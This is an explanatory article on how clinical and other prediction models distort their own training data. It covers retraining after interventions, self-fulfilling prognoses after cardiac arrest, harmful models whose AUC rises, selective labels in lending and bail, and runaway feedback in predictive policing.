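Developers often change the statistical method when they retrain. Liley and colleagues show that a better method can then produce a worse-looking model. They simulated patients with two risk factors, where the true risk rises smoothly with the sum of the two. The original model is deliberately crude and gives only two scores, 73.3% if the sum is above zero and 20% otherwise. The replacement is a logistic regression, which has the same form as the true risk and so ought to do better. The table shows by how many percentage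 points each model misses on average:

| Method | Training data | Compared with | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores | Before interventions | Untreated risk | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression | Before interventions | Untreated risk | 5.6 |
| Logistic regression | After interventions | Risk with the original score in use | 19.7 |
| Logistic regression | After interventions | Untreated risk | 21.5 |

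The regression does badly because it can't fit the pattern that the intervention creates in the data. The simulated doctors shift care from patients with low scores to patients with high ones. Two patients whose sums are just above and just below zero each have an untreated risk of about 50%. The crude model scores one at 73.3%, and extra care cuts that patient's risk to about 20%. It scores the other at 20%, and the loss of care raises that patient's risk to about 86%. A logistic regression on the sum can only fit a smooth curve that always rises or always falls, so it misses the sudden drop in risk between these two patients.

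The simulated intervention is drastic, so the example shows that the reversal is possible but not how large it usually is. A manager who compared last year's error of 12.4 with this year's 19.7 would still reject the better method. Liley and colleagues recommend fitting both methods to the same year's data before deciding. If the old method does just as badly on the new data, the intervention is a more likely cause of the higher error than the new method.

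A new model can be given the old model's prediction as an extra input, so that it can learn how people responded. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tries this on simulated outcomes built from a breast cancer dataset, and accuracy improves dramatically in some regions of the data. But the paper warns that a model trained only for accuracy may lead to too much or too little care, because its predictions now affect outcomes.

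### Three simulations in intensive care

Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated in 2023 how large these effects might be in hospitals. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes the data, 130,000 critical-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the results for three scenarios:

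| Simulated scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds a new one that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

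Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. In the retraining scenario, the researchers kept sensitivity at 90%, so the model still had to flag nine out of ten of the patients who died. Retraining therefore led to more false alarms. A model with a specificity of 80% wrongly flags 200 of every 1,000 survivors. Losing 9% of that specificity raises the number to 272, and losing 39% raises it to 512.

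*No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (Gotkine, 2023) quotes the researchers' explanation that preventing bad outcomes disrupts the relationship between how ill patients are on arrival and how they fare. In the drug example, suppose 1,000 severely ill patients have a 50% chance of dying and 1,000 mildly ill patients have a 10% chance. If we randomly choose one patient who died and one who survived, guessing that the more severely ill patient died is right about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. If doctors then treat all the severely ill patients and cut their risk to 10%, both groups have 100 deaths and the same guess is right only 50% of the time. A model trained on those records would not learn to flag severely ill patients, although half of them would die without the treatment.

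The kidney scenario shows that acting on an older model's predictions can affect the data used to build a new one. Kidney injury can lead to death, so doctors who prevent it also prevent some deaths, which changes the data for any later model that predicts death. Developers who exclude only the patients their own model flagged would leave these cases in the data. When two models run side by side, acting on one model's prediction can make the other's out of date within the same hospital stay. Mount Sinai notes that new predictions would need freshly gathered data, which may be expensive or impractical.

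The study used real admissions but simulated the use of the models. The percentages therefore depend on the researchers' assumptions about how doctors would respond to the predictions and how much their response would help. Real doctors ignore some alerts and already treat many of the patients a model would flag, each of which weakens the feedback loop. The simulation also can't show how many patients a retrained model would harm in practice, because lower specificity means more false alarms, and doctors may catch many of them.

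Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients' care a prediction has influenced. According to ACP Internist, they also want developers to simulate the updating strategy at each hospital before deploying a model there. Both steps seem sensible even if the true losses are at the low end of the range, because most of the proposed remedies rely on knowing when a prediction changed someone's care.

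### Asthma and pneumonia

Doctors also act on their own predictions, so the same distortion can exist before a hospital has any model. For example, the pneumonia model described earlier rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had often given them intensive care. Caruana (2017), a talk by the Microsoft researcher Rich Caruana, adds that people with asthma tended to seek care sooner.

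The developers discovered the problem because one of their methods produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. A neural network predicted more accurately, but nobody could read what it had learned. The developers reasoned that the network had probably picked up the same pattern. They could have removed that pattern, but they worried about other bad patterns that the rules had not revealed, so they decided against using the network on patients.

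In a readable model of pneumonia risk described by Caruana (2022) in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, histories of chest pain, heart disease and obstructed airways also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana recommends being suspicious when the estimated risk jumps at a round number, such as a particular age, because human decisions or policies almost always cause such jumps.

Caruana considers the same model right for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will do under the care they usually get, but the model needs correcting before doctors use it to decide whom to send home.

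The asthma case complicates the idea of an original score that is free from the effects of intervention. Liley and colleagues start from a period without a score, but asthma patients were already getting special care before the model existed, so going back to earlier data would not have helped. The developers needed the risk under each available treatment, here the risk at home and the risk in hospital. *The risks of risk assessment* recommends this for any model that guides treatment, under the name "prediction under interventions". The risk at home is hard to estimate because, as Caruana notes, it would be unethical to collect the right data by leaving asthma patients without care. If the hospital had sent these patients home, retraining could eventually have corrected the error, but only by using records of their deaths.

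### Evidence from models in use

There is much less evidence from models that doctors actually use. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) reports that publications on clinical risk models have increased nearly fourfold over three decades, but only a small fraction evaluate the models' effect on patients' outcomes.

There is some evidence that warnings can prevent enough deaths to distort the data. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) cites preliminary results from a randomized trial of an early warning system based on nurses' records, in which mortality fell by 35.6%. Another model that had predicted the number of deaths correctly before such a fall would afterwards predict about 55% more deaths than occurred. Retraining would remove that gap, and the new scores would include the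 effect of the warnings.

Whether live models decay for this reason is harder to establish. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One of them warns clinicians about patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. In its first year, clinicians had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who had the outcome within 30 days. In February 2021 the number rose to 136. Successful prevention would raise this number too, but the hospital had just extended the model to a much broader population. Among patients like those in the first year, it was 22, and prevention, chance or some other small change could explain the difference from 19.

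The other model predicted readmissions within 30 days. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no significant trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall in the last year. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate. For a hospital that wants to use the model to judge its own quality, retraining would make sense only if the model had become less accurate, because retraining after care improved would make the lower readmission rate the new baseline.

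*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It tested in live use a model that predicts death after surgery, and found a modest but statistically significant drop in how well the model ranked patients. Clinicians intervened in some cases because of the model's output, which could explain the drop. However, the patients also differed from those in the original training data, which could explain it equally well.

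Retraining can also work as intended. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) replayed emergency-department records from 2018 to 2023. A model that was never retrained ranked a random pair of patients correctly 87.5% of the time. Retraining it every six months raised this to 89.3%, and retraining it quarterly did no better. Nobody had acted on these predictions, so the records contained changes in patients and practice but none that the model had caused. Liley and colleagues say that ordinary retraining is appropriate in this case.

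These studies support the claims that warnings can prevent many deaths, that models in use drift, and that retraining helps when the predictions haven't influenced the data. But none of them measures how much worse a live model gets when its developers retrain it on patients whom its own warnings helped, so there is still no real-world figure to compare with the simulation's 9% to 39%. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction can't provide that figure, because patients and treatments change over the same period. A holdout group would separate the model's effect from those changes, but the patients in it would go without the warning.

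## Withholding help: omissions that make a bad forecast come true

If a forecast of a poor outcome leads doctors to withhold treatment, a patient who could have recovered may die, and the death then counts as evidence that the forecast was right. A warning that leads to effective treatment has the opposite effect on the record, because it can look like a false alarm afterwards.

### Coma after cardiac arrest

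When someone's heart stops, the brain goes without oxygen, and most patients whom doctors revive are still in a coma an hour later. Over the next few days, doctors test reflexes, brain waves and blood to estimate the chance of recovery. If the forecast is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (2023), withdrawing life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, where it happens to 40% to 80% of comatose survivors.

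Almost all patients die after their doctors withdraw life support because of a poor neurological forecast. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026), 68 of 69 such patients died in the hospital.

The forecast behind such a decision is that the patient would not recover even if treatment continued. Once treatment stops, the patient's death can't show whether the forecast was right. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that the record shows a poor forecast followed by a poor outcome whether or not the patient would have recovered with treatment. They call the forecast a transformative self-fulfilling prophecy if the patient would have recovered, and an operative one if the outcome would have been poor anyway. Merton's definition covers only transformative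 prophecies, because he required the belief to start out false. Mertens (2024) argues in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* for including both, since it is often impossible to tell afterwards which kind a particular case was.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 200 coma patients would recover if treatment continued. A test flags 100 of the 200 as hopeless, including 10 who would have recovered. Its false-positive rate, the share of potential recoveries that it flags, is 10 out of 50, or 20%. But doctors withdraw life support from everyone the test flags, and all 100 die. The record contains 40 recoveries, none of them flagged, so the false-positive rate appears to be zero.

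Mistakes in the other direction stay visible. The test missed 60 patients who did badly despite continued treatment, and some of them may survive with severe brain damage, which is distressing for families and doctors. Mertens and colleagues worry that this one-sided feedback makes doctors lean towards poor forecasts. Developers could drift the same way. Say they try a more pessimistic cutoff, which flags 30 of the 60 missed patients but also 10 more who would have recovered:

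| | Original cutoff | Pessimistic cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would have recovered | 10 | 20 |
| Flagged, would have done badly anyway | 90 | 120 |
| Not flagged, recover | 40 | 30 |
| Not flagged, do badly | 60 | 30 |
| True false-positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| False-positive rate in the record | 0% | 0% |
| Share of recorded poor outcomes that the test flagged | 62.5% | 82% |

The pessimistic cutoff doubles the number of avoidable deaths, but anyone who compared the two cutoffs on recorded outcomes would choose it, because it appears to catch more poor outcomes with no false alarms.

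An error does occasionally come to light. Mertens gives the example of a patient who unexpectedly starts breathing after doctors remove the ventilator. But a patient who needed the ventilator for another week to recover would still die.

### How hidden errors reach the next test

Mertens and colleagues describe three ways these hidden errors distort research. In one, a new test inherits the mistakes of an old one. Suppose researchers are evaluating a test that applies machine learning to brain-wave recordings, while hiding its results from the treating doctors. The doctors still rely on an established test, such as one that checks whether a nerve signal from the arm reaches the cortex. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false-positive rate of 7.7% for that test. When it wrongly predicts that a patient won't recover and the doctors withdraw life support, the patient dies. If the new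 test had correctly predicted recovery, the researchers will count its prediction as a mistake, and adjusting the test to fit the record will make it repeat the old test's error.

Errors also arise when doctors can see the new test's results before anyone knows whether the test works. A researcher's hunch that some brain-wave pattern is a bad sign may then contribute to a decision to withdraw life support, and the patient's death seems to confirm the hunch. In one review that Mertens and colleagues cite, only 9 of 73 studies reported keeping the results from the treating doctors. Doctors sometimes need to see the recording, because it may also reveal seizures that need treatment. Mertens and colleagues recommend removing patients from the study data once their data have informed their care.

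Finally, once a new test enters regular use, its own forecasts lead to deaths that seem to confirm them. Developers who retrain the test on those deaths will at best preserve its false positives and at worst make each version more pessimistic than the last, as in the table. Mertens and colleagues prefer to train only on outcomes that current tests haven't influenced, though they admit there may be too few of these.

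*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving influenced outcomes less statistical weight instead. That reduces the bias only if treatment continued for enough comparable patients. If doctors withdraw life support from everyone with a certain test result, the data for that result contain only influenced deaths, so giving them less weight can't reduce the bias.

### Harm that makes a model look better

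Hospitals often monitor a model by checking how well it ranks patients, usually with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that a random patient who had the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The influenza score had an AUC of about 0.79. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's AUC can rise because its use harms patients.

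In a hypothetical example, a medical center wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner on average, so the center withholds radiotherapy from them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

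Suppose there are 1,000 patients in each group (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | Survivors, fast-growing tumors | Survivors, slow-growing tumors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 400 | 500 | 0.55 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumors | 200 | 500 | 0.66 |

Under the old policy, 56% of the survivors had slow-growing tumors, as did 45% of those who died. With only two groups, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, or 0.55. Under the new policy, the shares are 71% and 38%, which gives an AUC of 0.66. The model looks better because 200 more patients have died. If radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumors, the center could have avoided just as many treatments, without any additional deaths, by withdrawing it from those patients instead.

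van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if its use leaves a group of patients worse off than under the previous policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, which ties the term to a measurement. Their theory makes these assumptions:

- The model divides patients into two groups by a single yes-or-no characteristic.
- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one.
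- With the model, they treat only one of the two groups.
- The share of patients in each group stays the same.

Treatment then changes for only one group, and the AUC rises if the outcomes of the two groups move further apart. Whether that is good news depends on which group changed:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the better forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
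| Patients with the better forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worse forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worse forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the top row. The bottom row fits the earlier example in which treating all severely ill patients saved lives but made severity useless for ranking patients.

If a treatment helps both groups, withdrawing it from the group with the worse forecast can never lower the AUC. This is true however well the model ranked patients in the past, so good results in earlier validation studies don't rule out harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a harmful model's AUC could rise by more than 0.1, and that a harmful model could keep or improve its AUC even without extreme treatment effects.

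Doctors use forecasts to withhold treatment. One purpose of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is to spare patients with a poor forecast from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. But few hospitals have a past policy as simple as treating everyone or no one, and the theory doesn't yet cover policies in between. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their table only for working out whether a model did harm after a hospital introduced it without a proper evaluation.

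### Why a model that stays calibrated has changed nothing

A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy case. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20% survived after they stopped getting radiotherapy. However, hospitals often respond to such a gap by retraining the model. The new version predicts 20%, these patients still get no radiotherapy, and 20% survive again. This version is calibrated both before and after its release, even though the harmful policy continues.

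van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about such models. Suppose a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated when doctors use it to decide whom to treat. Then for each group, either the treatment hasn't changed or it makes no difference to the predicted outcome. The reason is that a single forecast can match both the old survival rate and the new one only if the two are equal. They conclude that a model that stays calibrated in this way is no use for treatment decisions.

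That claim is slightly too strong, because the result concerns only the predicted outcome. If the center had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumors and their survival had stayed at 50%, the model would have remained calibrated, but 1,000 people would have avoided the side effects. The proof also covers only two groups. In a larger model, many different patients share the same score, and a new treatment policy could save some of them and kill as many others without affecting calibration.

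### A survival forecast that falls to zero

Retraining can also make a harmful forecast more extreme. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a heart-lung support machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Because ECMO is expensive and can cause serious complications, a hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, these patients don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance.

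ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no way of noticing. Telling the model who received ECMO wouldn't help, because no recent transplant patient did. The influenza score's developers could use data from unvaccinated people, but the rule here allows no exceptions, so there is no comparable group.

The cutoff also makes chance errors permanent, but only pessimistic ones. Suppose the true survival rate for these patients on ECMO is 12%, and the hospital has records of 100 of them. The chance that nine or fewer survived is more than one in five. That would put the forecast below the cutoff, and the hospital would stop using ECMO for this group. If 15 had survived, the forecast would be too optimistic, but the hospital would keep using ECMO and later records would correct the estimate.

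### What a doctor's refusal can reveal

A doctor who puts a transplant patient on ECMO despite a poor forecast, or continues life support for a coma patient whom a test has flagged, creates the kind of record that could correct the forecast. Treatment gives the patient a chance to recover, which would contradict the forecast. The override in the influenza example may instead have prevented the outcome that would have exposed the model's error.

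One patient's outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was right. A recovery refutes the claim that the patient had no chance, but if the forecast was a 10% chance, we should expect one patient in ten to recover. A death despite treatment doesn't prove that other patients with the same forecast are beyond help. Suppose the test for coma patients is wrong about 10 of the 100 patients it flags, and doctors continue treatment for 10 of the 100, chosen at random. There is about a one-in-three chance that none of the treated patients will recover, which would make the test look infallible.

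Doctors don't choose at random, however. They are more likely to refuse when they have noticed an encouraging sign that the test missed. If five of their 10 patients recover, the test seems to be wrong half the time, although it is wrong about only one flagged patient in ten. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that large datasets may make it possible to find patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. Developers who use such cases would also need to know why treatment continued. Cases where it continued because of a family's religious convictions would be more representative than cases where it continued because of a doctor's hunch, since the convictions probably have less to do with the patient's chances.

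Doctors also depart from forecasts by limiting treatment when the prognosis is uncertain. In *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (2023), they did so early for about a third of these patients. Leaving only flagged patients out of the training data would therefore leave in some deaths that followed from a decision to stop treatment.

### Evidence from patients whose treatment continued

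Better evidence comes from groups of patients whose doctors rarely withdrew life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients from eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. The study excluded anyone whose doctors had withdrawn life support in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had recovered with at most moderate disability.

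The table shows how many of the patients who recovered well had test results that pointed to a poor outcome. It uses each patient's last result in the period:

| Warning sign | First 7 days | First 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Highly abnormal brain waves | 2 of 19 (11%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

Combining warning signs was more reliable. Of the 15 patients with at least two signs in the first week, one recovered well, and that patient had none by the second week. All 16 with at least two signs in the second week had a poor outcome. Goetze and colleagues report similar results from a Korean registry, analyzed in Youn, Park and colleagues (2022), *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, and from an Italian study in which doctors did not withdraw life support. Neither study had a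 false positive for any recommended pair of tests.

This is good evidence that a careful forecast in the second week isn't merely self-fulfilling. But doctors usually withdraw life support between the third and the tenth day, when single tests are still often wrong. The German numbers are also small. None of the 16 patients recovered, but the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 20%. The doctors also knew the test results, which may have influenced later care. Even where withdrawal is illegal or frowned upon, a forecast of a poor outcome may lead doctors to treat a patient less intensively.

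Excluding patients whose life support ended early could also distort the results. Goetze and colleagues found that the test results of 39 such patients were at least as bad as those of patients with poor outcomes. This makes it less likely that many of them would have recovered, though it can't rule out mistakes in individual cases.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, took another approach. They asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at one center, 867 of which followed withdrawal of life support because of a poor neurological forecast. The rest resulted from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Small groups of experts estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued:

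| Estimated chance | At least one expert | All experts on the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of patients | 16% of patients |
| 10% or more | 14% of patients | 1% of patients |

The experts thought most of these patients had little or no chance, but they often disagreed about who had some. Their estimates may be too low, because they knew the patients had died and their own experience came from similar deaths. The timing of the withdrawals is also concerning, because half of those made for neurological reasons happened within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke up took longer than 91 hours.

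### The cost of finding out

Waiting longer would expose more false alarms, but continuing treatment can also harm patients. Besides the 33 German patients who recovered well, 25 were alive after a year with moderately severe or severe disability. Some may have been glad to be alive, but others may have been in a condition they would never have accepted. Mertens and colleagues argue that doctors who continue treatment against a credible poor forecast, just to see whether it is right, risk causing the outcome the patient wanted to avoid. They think good care often requires stopping treatment, even though doctors then can't learn whether the forecast was right.

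Treating patients with poor odds may also harm others. If 9% of transplant patients survive on ECMO, a hospital has to treat about 11 of them to save one, and the machine may be unavailable to someone with better odds. Elmer and colleagues add that a family can reasonably choose to stop treatment even when recovery is possible, for example because the patient would not have wanted the life likely to follow.

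A short delay is easier to justify than open-ended treatment. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors should not withdraw life support on neurological grounds alone in the first 72 hours. Most of the false alarms in the German study would have come after that limit, since the typical test in the first week was on day four or five.

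Hospitals can also stop treatment without counting the death as a correct forecast. Not counting it does the patient no harm, but it leaves researchers with very little to learn from. At Elmer and colleagues' center, 26% of all comatose patients had a good outcome. If all 1,431 patients in the review might have recovered, the share who could have had a good outcome is anywhere between 26% and 86%.

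## Decisions that determine which outcomes are recorded

When a bank rejects a loan application, it has no outcome to record, because there is no loan to repay or default on. By contrast, when doctors withdraw life support after a poor forecast, the record still contains an outcome, even if it is misleading. Loan data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. Similarly, an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires, and a court learns whether a defendant would commit another offense before trial only if a judge releases the defendant.

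A model trained on a bank's past loans therefore estimates the chance of default among applicants whom somebody decided to approve, but the bank wants to know the chance among all applicants. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), the model estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) and the bank wants P(*Y* | *X*), where *Y* is default, *X* is the applicant's characteristics, and *D* = 1 means the applicant was approved.

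### Which mistakes a lender discovers

Suppose a bank earns $200 on every loan that a customer repays and loses $800 on every default. It breaks even when 20% of borrowers default, so it lends to everyone whose predicted risk is below 20%.

If the model predicts that 10% of a group will default when the true rate is 30%, the bank lends to them, 30% default, and the next retraining corrects the prediction. But if the model predicts 30% when the true rate is 10%, the bank lends to no one in the group, so retraining has no new outcomes to learn from and the prediction stays at 30%. The ECMO cutoff made pessimistic errors permanent in the same way.

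A loan officer can expose the error by overriding the model. If she lends to 50 people from the rejected group and five default, the estimated risk is 5/50, or 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) ≈ 0.042, or about four percentage points. If the true risk were 30%, the chance of five or fewer defaults would be less than one in a thousand. So 50 loans are enough to show that the model is probably wrong, if these borrowers are typical of the group.

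Even then, the score may not change enough to alter the bank's decisions. Suppose the 30% came from 200 loans made during a recession, 60 of which defaulted. Adding the officer's loans gives 65 defaults out of 250, or 26%, and the bank keeps rejecting the group. The default rate would fall below 20% only after more than 200 such overrides, unless the developers give recent loans more weight.

How the officer chose the 50 people is a bigger problem. Suppose the model was right that 30% of the group would default. One in five people in the group has a signed job offer, which the application form doesn't ask about. Only 10% of those people would default, compared with 35% of the others. If the officer lends only to applicants with a job offer, about five of the 50 will default, and the record will look the same as before. If the bank assumes the 10% rate applies to the whole group and lends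 to everyone in it, 30% of the borrowers will default.

More overrides of this kind wouldn't correct the estimate. With 200 of them, the standard error falls to two points, but the estimate is still off by 20 points. Adding the job offer to the form would help, just as recording the patient's breathlessness in her chart might have improved the influenza score.

### Accuracy among approved applicants

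Selective labels also make a model's errors hard to notice. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants whom the model correctly rates at a 10% risk of default and another 1,000 whom it rates at 30%, though their true risk is also 10%. The bank lends only to the first group, and 100 of them default, as predicted. The model looks perfectly calibrated on these loans, but it overestimates the risk of the other half of the applicants by 20 percentage points.

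Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that this can undermine legal oversight. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and American employment law asks whether a less discriminatory procedure would serve the employer as well. Measurements that leave out everyone the system rejected may give the wrong answer to either question. Missing outcomes don't always prevent a firm conclusion, though. For some algorithms, Liu and colleagues can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. (They measure accuracy by the share of wrong classifications, and fairness by whether both groups get each decision equally often.)

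A biased decision-maker can make the group he mistreats look better in the data. Suppose police officers search 100 people from one group on strong suspicion and find contraband on 30 of them. They search 300 people from another group on weak suspicion and find it on 45. A model trained on the searches will rate the first group at 30% and the second at 15%. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) analyzes this kind of reversal and identifies selective labels as one of the three elements that produce it. But if the developers count finds instead of calculating a rate, the second group looks worse, with 45 against 30. The same prejudice can therefore make the mistreated group look better or worse, depending on what the developers train the model to predict.

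### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Banks and courts usually have several decision-makers, some more lenient than others. If cases go to them at random, applicants whom a strict officer rejected resemble some whom a lenient officer approved. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this similarity to compare a model with human decision-makers, through a method called contraction.

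Suppose two loan officers each get 1,000 applications. The lenient officer approves 900 and the strict one approves 600. To test the model, an analyst starts with the lenient officer's 900 loans and removes the 300 with the highest predicted risk. That leaves 600 loans, all with known outcomes. If 45 of these defaulted, compared with 60 of the strict officer's 600, the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) reports that this study and a later one by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found algorithms that could outperform some bail judges.

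The comparison slightly favors the model, because the lenient officer has already rejected 100 applicants, perhaps using information that the model lacks. It also doesn't measure how those 100 would have fared. The method therefore works best when at least one decision-maker approves almost everyone.

Chen and colleagues go further and try to recover the risk itself. Suppose each officer receives 1,000 applications with identical records. The strict officer approves 200, of which 10 default. The lenient officer approves 600, of which 60 default. If the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict officer did, his 400 extra loans account for the 50 extra defaults, a default rate of 12.5%.

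For two officers, Chen and colleagues' formula amounts to this division. It gives the risk for the whole group only if the officers' difference in leniency is unrelated to any hidden information that predicts default. For the answer to be right in this example, 65 of the 400 people whom both officers reject would have to default. Nobody can check that, and officers who approve the safest applicants first would reject riskier people. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong. Without those assumptions, one can conclude from the lenient officer's records only that between 60 and 460 of every 1,000 applicants (6% to 46%) would default. Chen and colleagues derive ranges of this kind and train models to perform well across them.

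In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) writes that new work by Ben-Michael and colleagues clarifies and improves the usual rules of thumb and applies the results to a real criminal justice setting. But comparing decision-makers can't reveal the outcomes of people whom all of them reject.

### Filling gaps with decisions that experts agree on

Some cases always get the same decision. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Reweighting the released defendants can't correct for the missing outcomes, because none of them represents the people judges always detain.

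Their solution is to treat the experts' agreement as evidence about the outcome. It works as follows:

1. The developers train a model to predict the human decision, which is on record for every case.
2. They find the cases where the decision that would reveal the outcome has a predicted chance below some small limit, such as 5%.
3. They enter the outcome that the experts' decision implies, as if someone had observed it.
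4. They train the risk model on these cases together with the observed ones.

A test of this method used 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014 to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose workers decide which calls to investigate. The model predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from the home within two years. This outcome is known only for calls that led to an investigation. Calls of a kind that workers almost always dismissed went into the data as cases without a removal.

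On the real data, filling in the missing outcomes made no difference to overall accuracy. Workers seldom agreed so strongly on dismissing a call, and the ordinary model already gave such calls low scores. In a partly simulated version, workers dismissed far more calls, and the ordinary model wrongly rated many of them as risky. Filling in the outcomes corrected those ratings. But the simulation assumed that the workers were right about every call they dismissed, so it couldn't show what happens when they are wrong.

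In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues later extended the method to decisions that only one expert has made. They estimate how strongly each worker's past decisions influence the model that predicts the workers' choices. They infer that the workers would agree when a confident prediction rests on many workers' decisions, but not when it rests on those of one or two. The approach found families whom workers consistently considered at risk but whom the model trained on removals did not identify as such. A visit may help such a family even if the child doesn't need to be removed, so the workers may have been looking for something broader than the risk of removal that the model predicted.

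The method fails if experts share a mistake. Suppose the bank's wrongly rejected group has 2,000 applicants, and the officer's 50 overrides are the only loans. Approvals make up 2.5% of the decisions, so the method would count the other 1,950 applicants as defaults. Adding the five actual defaults gives 1,955 out of 2,000, which raises the estimated risk from 30% to 98%, when the true figure is 10%. The officer's 45 repaid loans were the best evidence against the model, but they hardly affect the estimate.

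The calculation would be wrong even if the bank had been right about the 30%, because the bank would still have expected 70% of these people to repay. The method is suitable only when a consistent decision means the experts are nearly certain of the outcome.

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out. They suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions affect demographic groups unequally, but they don't consider the check conclusive. Unequal effects could reflect a real difference in risk, and a comparison by race or sex might miss a shared mistake about people with irregular incomes, for example.

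### Police patrols and runaway feedback

A lender's error against a group can persist without growing, whereas police patrols can make a small initial difference between areas grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an urn of red and black balls, which represent crime records for areas A and B. Every day, the one police officer responsible for both areas draws a ball, goes to area A if it is red or area B if it is black, and puts the ball back. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of the same color. Areas with more recorded crime therefore get more patrols.

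Suppose both areas have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, the long-run share of patrols in area A is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. With 100 balls of each color, the share will probably settle between 43% and 57%. Chance events in the early records have a lasting effect, and the system never learns that the crime rates are equal.

If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, the share of patrols in B approaches 100%. Patrols record slightly more crimes per visit in B, so B gets more visits, which lead to more recorded crimes. But if the urn started with one ball of each color and chance played no part, B would reach 90% of the patrols only after billions of recorded crimes.

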